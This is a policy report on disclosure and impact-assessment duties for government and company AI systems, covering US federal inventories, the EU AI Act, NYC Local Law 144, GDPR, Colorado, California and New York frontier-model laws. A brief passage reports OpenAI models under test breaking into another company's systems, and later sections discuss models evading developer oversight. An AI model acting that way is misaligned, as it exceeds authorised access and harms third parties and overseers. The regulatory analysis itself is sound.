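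The list has grown quickly since then. The December 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries, of which agencies flagged 227 as affecting people's rights or safety, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports 3,611 entries in a later version. Some of this growth probably reflects better reporting, so it is a poor measure of how fast agencies are adopting AI. Of the 3,611 systems, 1,479 were not yet in use, so readers can ask about them before they affect anyone.

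Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* used the 2024 inventories to show that agencies had no access to the source code of more than 100 algorithms that could affect people's safety or rights. The Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring a system to predict chronic disease, reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

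Gizmodo could find this because agencies had to answer specific questions about each system. A short description of the system's purpose and benefits, as in Canada's first register, would not have revealed that an agency could not inspect the code. The agencies supplied the answers themselves, which suggests that officials will sometimes admit an embarrassing fact when asked directly. New York's employers left the automation box blank on every layoff notice, but the question they faced was vaguer and they had more to lose by answering it.

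Disclosure alone did not force agencies to fix the problems. In 2024 they also had to publish plans for complying with new rules on risky AI. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) reports that only about half did so by the September deadline. AI CERTs reports that 206 systems in the December inventory had extensions, so an official or journalist could see that a system was risky before the agency had to meet the rules for managing it.

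### Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act will require many public bodies to do a similar assessment, but they will have to send it to a regulator. Under Article 27, public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess how a high-risk AI system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must also do this assessment, whether or not they provide a public service. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets public benefits, rank job applicants or help assess asylum claims. Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, do not need the assessment.

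Article 27 requires the assessment to describe how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people it will affect. The assessment must also set out the likely harms to those groups, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Article 27 has no scoring formula, so an organisation cannot move its system into a lower category by gaining a point. But without a score, an authority will find it harder to compare assessments. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a standard questionnaire, which should make this easier.

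An organisation that has finished its assessment must notify the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, and send it the completed questionnaire. The organisation does not have to wait for a reply. It must update the assessment if the answers go out of date. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the system's supplier. This saves work when hundreds of town councils buy the same product, but it could also fill the regulator's files with near-identical documents that contain little detail about how each council uses the product.

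The public will see less than the regulator. Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings and a link to the supplier's entry. A bank does not have to register its use, so only the regulator will receive its assessment. Entries for police, migration and border systems omit the summary and go into a section of the database that the public cannot read. Mistakes in these areas can do the most damage to people's rights, though some secrecy about police methods is justified.

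Penalties for failing to carry out an assessment will depend heavily on national law. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking certain rules. These include the general duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, but not Article 27, which requires the assessments. A country that sets only a small penalty for a missing assessment may therefore get few assessments.

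These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament voted to amend the Act on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the changes on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 27 now applies from 2 December 2027, as does the duty on employers to tell workers about high-risk systems. Registration by public authorities should in practice begin then too, because it depends on the same high-risk classification. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models do not follow this timetable.

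Legislators had practical reasons for the delay. According to a document published by the French Sénat, some countries had been late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. If the original date had stood, some public bodies would have had to send in their assessments before there was a regulator to receive them.

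## What happened when private firms had to assess and disclose decision software?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law or are not covered by it. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company must consult a regulator only if its own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. Colorado dropped its requirement for yearly impact assessments before it took effect. California requires companies to file information about their assessments, but the first filings are not due until April 2028.

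### Which hiring tools New York City covers

The City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* at the end of that year. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

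The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" the employer's judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

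A bank and a retailer could therefore buy the same program for scoring CVs and have different duties. The law applies if the bank interviews whoever scores highest, but not if the retailer's recruiters give the score the same weight as a written test and a reference. Only the bank's applicants would then be entitled to an audit and a notice. The retailer also judges for itself how much weight its recruiters give the score, and outsiders cannot easily check.

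An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process. But the employer doesn't have to provide one, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), an article from the New York State Society of CPAs.

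Employers that break the law face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so an employer cannot easily estimate what it risks by ignoring the rules.

### How the audit measures bias

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a program screens 500 men and 500 women, and passes 200 of the men (40 per cent) and 140 of the women (28 per cent). The impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70. Auditors calculate the same ratio for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

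American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example must publish its figure of 0.70 but may keep using the program unchanged.

Other laws against discrimination still apply, which gives employers a reason not to publish a bad result. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue, or draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces those laws. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers might reasonably consider a city fine the smaller risk.

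When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that this may not reflect how employers use the scores. If an employer interviews only the top 5 per cent, two groups could have equal shares above the median while hardly anyone from one group gets an interview.

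### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job applicant could find the audits and notices. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search the websites of 391 employers, along with the employers' pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

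The students found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. This limitation does not explain the shortage of audits, which employers must post publicly. The sample was also mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers in other parts of the job market may behave differently.

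According to Wright and colleagues, the 95 per cent of employers without a published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Others might not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding an audit. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. GAO could check plant-closing notices against a federal list of closures and layoffs, but New York has no similar list of the software that employers use.

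The employers' replies to the researchers suggest that much depends on how the law defines what it covers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it.

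The law has therefore changed what some employers do, although it gives applicants very little information. Nobody knows whether this has reduced discrimination. Employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be either more or less biased than the software.

### What the published audits reveal

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This may reflect which employers publish more than how the tools perform. In interviews for a related study, auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8 for some group. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the students began their search.

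Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), searched for more than a year and found 116 audits published by November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted. Some employers therefore did publish results that could embarrass them.

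Missing data make even the good results hard to trust. In 83 per cent of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If the program in the earlier example had passed 170 of the 500 women, their selection rate would be 34 per cent and their impact ratio 0.85, above the threshold. But another 100 applicants might not have stated their sex. If all of them were women and the program rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 170 out of 600, or 28 per cent, and the ratio to 0.71. If all of them were women and the program passed them, the ratio would rise to 1.13.

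Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Some audits contain little or no information about the employer that posts them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same product, so a company can post an audit based mainly on other companies' applicants. Auditors can also use test data if there is not enough real data, and 16 per cent of the audit reports did so. In one case, the auditor appears to have generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which would not show how the tool treats real people.

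An employer's results are also hard to follow over time. Some companies posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

The city keeps no central collection of audits. Both research teams recommend one, and Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency. A central collection would preserve old results and save applicants from searching through websites. It would not reveal employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them.

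### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. An applicant who hears nothing back may not know that software was involved, let alone whether the law covers it. People who did want to complain had trouble reaching the right office. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*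 that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits for employers.

The department had also reviewed audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. The department had an internal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither.

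The department's choice of companies was arguably a bigger weakness. It took the 32 names from the Cornell and ACLU researchers' list of employers that had published an audit, so it checked employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, had already explained some of these difficulties to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the city passed the law.

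The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but null compliance would leave little evidence either way. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, more technical advice and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because they leave employers that publish nothing with little reason to expect an inspection.

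The department blamed limited resources, but WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given it more money, staff and technical expertise. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department, with its own website for complaints.

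### When a European company must consult its regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more kinds of software than the New York law. Under Article 35, an organisation must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. A typical example is software that profiles people extensively and makes important decisions about them, such as whether to offer them a job. The organisation does not routinely have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone.

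Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, to consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the assessment indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate the risk". Read literally, this could mean the risk before any safeguards, in which case companies would have to consult the authority about almost every assessment. European regulators instead interpret it as the risk that remains after the safeguards. The preamble supports this reading, since it refers to risks that the organisation cannot reduce by reasonable means.

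A company that plans to screen job applicants with software might rate the risk of unfair rejection as high. It then requires a recruiter to review every rejection and rates the remaining risk as medium, so it does not have to consult the authority. If the recruiters approve each rejection after a few seconds, their review does little to prevent unfair rejections, but the authority has no reason to ask about it.

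A company that admits to a high remaining risk must send the authority its assessment and wait up to eight weeks for a reply, which the authority can extend by six weeks in complex cases. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it gives written advice and can forbid the company to go ahead. Failing to consult can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But to impose the fine, the authority must discover that the company underestimated the risk, probably because someone complained or something went wrong.

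There is a good argument for this filter. Authorities could not read every assessment in detail, and a company that wants to avoid consultation has a strong reason to add safeguards, which is what the law is meant to achieve. But a company can also avoid consultation by describing its safeguards generously, so a low number of consultations could mean either that companies have made their systems safer or that they have rated themselves leniently. Canadian departments also rate their own systems, but they must publish their answers.

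### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but asked legislators to reconsider it before its planned start in February 2026. In 2025 they could not agree on amendments and instead postponed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In May 2026 they replaced the law with SB 26-189. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describe the main changes.

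| | Original law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" an important decision |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Risk-management programme | Required | None |
| General duty of care | Reasonable care | None |
| Start date | February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

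Under the original law, companies would have kept their assessments on file and given them to the attorney general only on request. But they would have had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had discriminated against people.

Under SB 26-189, most information goes to the person affected. A company must tell people before it uses a covered system to make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must give them further information within 30 days, according to National Law Review. In some circumstances, they can correct their data or ask a person to review the decision. The company must keep records for at least three years.

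This information is probably more useful to a rejected tenant than an impact assessment in a company's files, because it arrives when the tenant has a reason to read it. A tenant whose record wrongly shows an unpaid debt can ask for a correction. But one tenant cannot see whether the system rejects some groups more often than others. A yearly assessment might have revealed such a pattern, and the new law doesn't require anyone to look for it.

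Companies in Colorado will also have to judge whether their software "materially influences" a decision, much as employers in New York City judge whether theirs "substantially assists" one. Colorado's attorney general must issue rules explaining "materially influences" by 1 January 2027, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Clear rules could prevent some of the uncertainty that weakened the New York law.

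Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, although companies will sometimes have 60 days to fix a problem first. Companies could owe duties from January that the state cannot yet enforce, because of a lawsuit over the original law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the original law was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case. LawFuel reports that a court order prevents the state from enforcing either version until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes its rules.

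### California's filing requirement

The California Privacy Protection Agency will at least know which companies say they have carried out an assessment. Its rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require companies covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before they begin any of six kinds of activity, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). One of the six is using automated technology to make significant decisions about people, including hiring decisions. Others, such as selling personal information, have little to do with AI.

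Companies have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities they began before the rules took effect (Alston & Bird, 2026). They must review each assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA*, 2026).

The first filing is due on 1 April 2028 and covers assessments from 2026 and 2027. It includes a contact at the company, the period covered and the number of assessments carried out or updated, according to Ogletree Deakins. A senior executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the company did the assessments, LexBlog reports. The company keeps the full assessments but must hand them over within 30 days if the agency or the state's attorney general demands them.

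The agency can learn almost nothing about how a company's software works from a filing that reports four assessments. The filing mainly helps it decide which companies to question. This eases the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because companies with risky activities have to identify themselves. New York City has no such list of employers, and the GDPR does not require one.

An executive who risks a perjury charge should also think harder than one who can leave a checkbox blank on a layoff form. Skadden's *California’s Risk Assessment and Cybersecurity Audit Certification Requirements* (2026) warns companies that the filings are not merely administrative, and points to a recent privacy settlement of more than $12 million. But the executive certifies that an assessment took place, which is easier to prove than the soundness of its conclusions. As in Canada, an organisation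 that wrongly considers itself exempt will file nothing.

The filings will also be slow. A company that assessed a new hiring tool in January 2026 does not have to report it for 27 months, by which time the tool may have screened thousands of people. From 2028, companies will file each April for the previous calendar year, so the wait will be three to 15 months. This may be soon enough for an agency choosing which companies to inspect, but it is too late to help most applicants.

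### Objections about vagueness and cost

Employers in New York City had good reason to complain that the law was vague. The department held two rounds of rule-making and delayed enforcement twice. SHRM's *NYC Clarifies Who and What Is Covered Under AI Bias Law* says that the rules changed materially at each stage, which left employers unsure what they would have to do.

Wright and colleagues agree that the definition causes confusion, and they propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. Companies and inspectors could then tell from the product itself whether the law applied. The bank and the retailer in the earlier example would have the same duties. But many more employers would have to pay for an audit, including some whose recruiters hardly look at the scores.

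Cost was the main complaint in Colorado. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* calls the original requirements "onerous", and the rewrite removed most of them. California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the state privacy agency's draft rules exceeded its legal authority and conflicted with existing rights and exemptions. The agency later narrowed the rules to cover only decision software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The change spares many companies the expense, but it also gives them a familiar way to avoid the rules by saying that a person makes the final decision.

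Shifting more of the work to the companies that sell the software could reduce the cost. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the underlying data and code. A seller could test its product once for hundreds of customers. New York City could not easily require this, because many sellers are based outside its jurisdiction. A shared test would also miss the effect of each employer's choices, such as where it sets the passing score, so employers would still need to report their own selection rates.

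Employers' fear of lawsuits is harder to resolve. If legislators barred the use of a published audit as evidence against the employer that posted it, more employers would probably publish. But Local Law 144 does not require employers to fix a biased tool, so an applicant who finds a ratio of 0.70 has to seek a remedy under other laws. Barring the audit would remove some of the best evidence for that claim.

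## What must AI developers tell governments about models they use internally?

California requires the largest AI developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. European Union law probably covers some internal models too, but its wording is unclear about models that a company never sells. Neither California nor New York requires developers to report when they start using a new model internally. Both states also require developers to report only a narrow range of incidents. When OpenAI models being tested broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California's emergency office said the event did not meet the law's threshold.

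### Which developers California covers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model, so the law can apply long before anyone outside the company has used it.

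Most of the duties on internal use fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliated companies had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This test misses companies that sell nothing. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors, trains a model above the compute threshold and uses it only to design better models. Investment is not revenue, so the start-up would not have to send California an internal-use summary. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

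The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue test in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. It set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million that September.

SB 53 separates internal use from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, no later than the day it deploys a model. Neither internal use nor giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it requires that report. Giving a model to a testing contractor is therefore not deployment, but it is debatable whether the contractor's work counts as the developer's internal use.

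### The published framework

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

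The framework has to cover ten subjects, three of which concern internal use directly. The developer must describe how it:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft and tampering;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

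The law doesn't define "extensively". A developer might let 30 researchers try a new model for a week, then give it to 3,000 engineers, then allow it to run training experiments overnight. Kwon and Casper point out that the text doesn't specify whether "extensively" refers to how long the company uses the model, how much it uses it, or how heavily it relies on the results.

SB 53 also sets no standard for the review. The developer writes its own rules and violates the law if it breaks them. This gives the rules some legal force, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep them vague. A commitment to review models "at appropriate stages" is much harder to break than a commitment to review every model before ten employees have used it.

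### The internal-use summary

Under the law's main notification duty, a large frontier developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of whether using its own models internally could cause a catastrophe to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve the schedule, but it could presumably dispute whether it is reasonable.

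SB 53 specifies the contents of the public transparency report in detail, down to the languages a model supports, but does not do the same for the internal-use summary. A developer could apparently write that summary without naming a model or saying how many it uses. The duty also applies only if the developer has made an assessment. The law does not directly require one, although a developer would struggle to follow a framework on assessing internal risk without ever assessing it.

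A three-month cycle is slow compared with the pace at which companies release models. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. A developer that files every 91 days has a 42 in 91, or 46 per cent, chance of filing during a given 42-day period. The first summary that could cover such a model would therefore be slightly more likely than not to reach Cal OES after the model's release, when the developer would already have had to publish a transparency report. The summary is more useful for models that stay in-house for many months.

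Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need to know their contents, and nobody can obtain them under California's public records law. The office must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but it is not required to review the summaries. Kwon and Casper note that officials may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. The clause that allows this mentions incident reports and reports from employees but not internal-use summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES may share a worrying summary with an agency that has more expertise.

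### How public disclosure became a confidential summary

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of internal models. Legislators removed this requirement in amendments dated 5 September 2025, three weeks before the bill became law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm.

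The San Francisco Public Press attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other trade associations, including the state's chamber of commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

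There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because thieves and competitors could also read a public assessment. The legislature gave public safety as the reason for keeping these documents confidential.

However, SB 53 already had a way to handle sensitive passages. When a developer publishes a document under the law, it may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could have applied the same rule to internal-use assessments. The public would then have known that an assessment existed, even if parts of it were blacked out.

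The amendment also gives Cal OES only a summary of the assessment, although confidentiality usually allows a private reader to receive more detail than the public. Legislators could have required developers to hand over the full documents and still kept them secret.

### Incident deadlines and penalties

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report to Cal OES must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. It must also state whether the incident was associated with internal use. This is the only specific question about internal use that SB 53 requires developers to answer.

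The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks. A false statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable at the time. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent, but the state would first have to find out that a confidential summary was false or incomplete.

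### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's provisions on internal use, including the undefined word "extensively" and the quarterly confidential summary. Its main differences are a shorter deadline and a register.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice of internal use | Summary every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Similar quarterly summary |
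| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewed every two years |
| Geographical limit | None stated for models | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

Large developers will register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A financial regulator has more experience than an emergency office in examining reluctant companies, though it may not have more experience with AI.

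The geographical limit could matter more for internal models than for products. A chatbot sold across the United States is certain to have users in New York, but a company that builds a model in San Francisco can decide which of its offices may use it. If no one in New York has access, the company could argue that New York's rules don't apply to that model. California's rules would still apply, so if that argument succeeded, New York would mainly lose its own copy of the information and the faster incident report.

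Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will add independent audits from 2028. But it won't widen the range of incidents that governments hear about, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically, according to LawAI, a research institute. A shared definition makes compliance easier for companies that operate in all three states, but any mistake in it is repeated in all three laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

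### Models that a company never sells in Europe

The EU's AI Act was not written mainly for the internal use of frontier models, and whether it applies to such use depends on the distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is something people can use, such as a coding assistant that connects a model to a company's files.

Under the EU AI Act, a company can owe duties for an AI system once it places the system on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use" in the EU. Kwon and Casper conclude that a developer that builds an AI system for its own European staff can fall under the Act. But for general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. On a literal reading, a developer that never places a model on the market owes none of the duties that apply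 to models.

However, Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as if it were on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models used for real work, because a developer normally has to connect a model to tools and data before its staff can rely on it.

A developer could point out that the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices should qualify, but it is less clear whether one that writes the code for its next commercial model would. The developer could argue that the model is not essential, because its engineers would otherwise write the code themselves. A regulator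 could answer that the product now depends on the model, and could point to the statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was already generating about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code in 2025, which Kwon and Casper cite.

The developer could also argue that a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. Or it could rely on the Act's research exemptions, one for systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and another for research and testing before a product reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper think neither covers a system that speeds up commercial AI development, because the first excludes product research and the second excludes systems already in use. They acknowledge that the boundaries of these exemptions are untested.

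Regulators have the better argument when a model does much of the work on a company's products, because the recital's exemption would be pointless if it covered that use too. Their argument is much weaker when the model is used outside the EU. Most frontier developers are American, and one that kept a model away from its European offices could say it had not put that model into service in the EU.

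The outcome determines how much the EU's AI Office learns. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, a developer must send a detailed Model Report when it places one of the most capable models on the market. The Code sets that timing because it explains how to meet the Act's duties, which for models begin with market placement. For a model that is not on the market, the AI Office mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

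Kwon and Casper conclude that European regulators still don't know what specific internal models can do. This is in tension with their own reading of Recital 97. If an internal model counts as being on the market, its developer should owe a Model Report, from which the AI Office would learn far more than Cal OES does from a summary. Otherwise, the office may learn less than Cal OES.

Article 52 of the Act raises the same question. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the computing threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. That could be months before release, and earlier than any of the other laws require notice. But the Act defines a provider of a model as a company that places it on the market. A developer that intends to keep its model in-house can therefore argue that the duty does not apply, though one with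 firm plans to sell the model would struggle to do so.

### Are the three gaps real?

Kwon and Casper examined these laws in early 2026 and identified three gaps: unclear scope, fixed assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators who cannot know which systems exist. The legal texts support all three findings, though not always for the reasons Kwon and Casper give.

In California, the missing definition of "extensive" internal use matters less than they suggest. They treat it as critical because it leaves unclear when regulated use begins, but the word appears only in the clause about when a developer reviews its assessments. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries to Cal OES are not limited to extensive use, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use of a model limited. The vague word may still delay the review, and therefore the assessment that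 the summary describes. The $500 million revenue threshold seems a more serious gap, because it can exempt a company from the summaries altogether.

The problem of fixed assessments is worse in California than Kwon and Casper describe. They read the law as combining quarterly reports with updates triggered by the developer's own criteria, since a framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. But SB 53 ties those disclosures to the public transparency report, which is due only when the developer releases a model. For internal use, the law adds only "written updates, as appropriate" to the regular schedule. A developer could connect a model to its training systems the day after it files a summary, and no clause clearly requires it to tell Cal OES before the next summary.

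The European Code deals with changes to a model better, at least as written. It requires a developer to update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially. Its examples are access to new tools and more computing power during use, and an engineer can recognise either without judging how dangerous the model has become. But the developer still decides whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety, and the requirement applies only to models that already have a Model Report.

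Regulators don't know which systems exist, and this is the hardest gap to close. New York's register will list companies but not their models. California has no register, but large developers there must publish their frameworks, so those that comply can be identified. An official who reads that a developer "assessed its internally used models and found the risk acceptable" would not know whether the assessment covered two models or 20.

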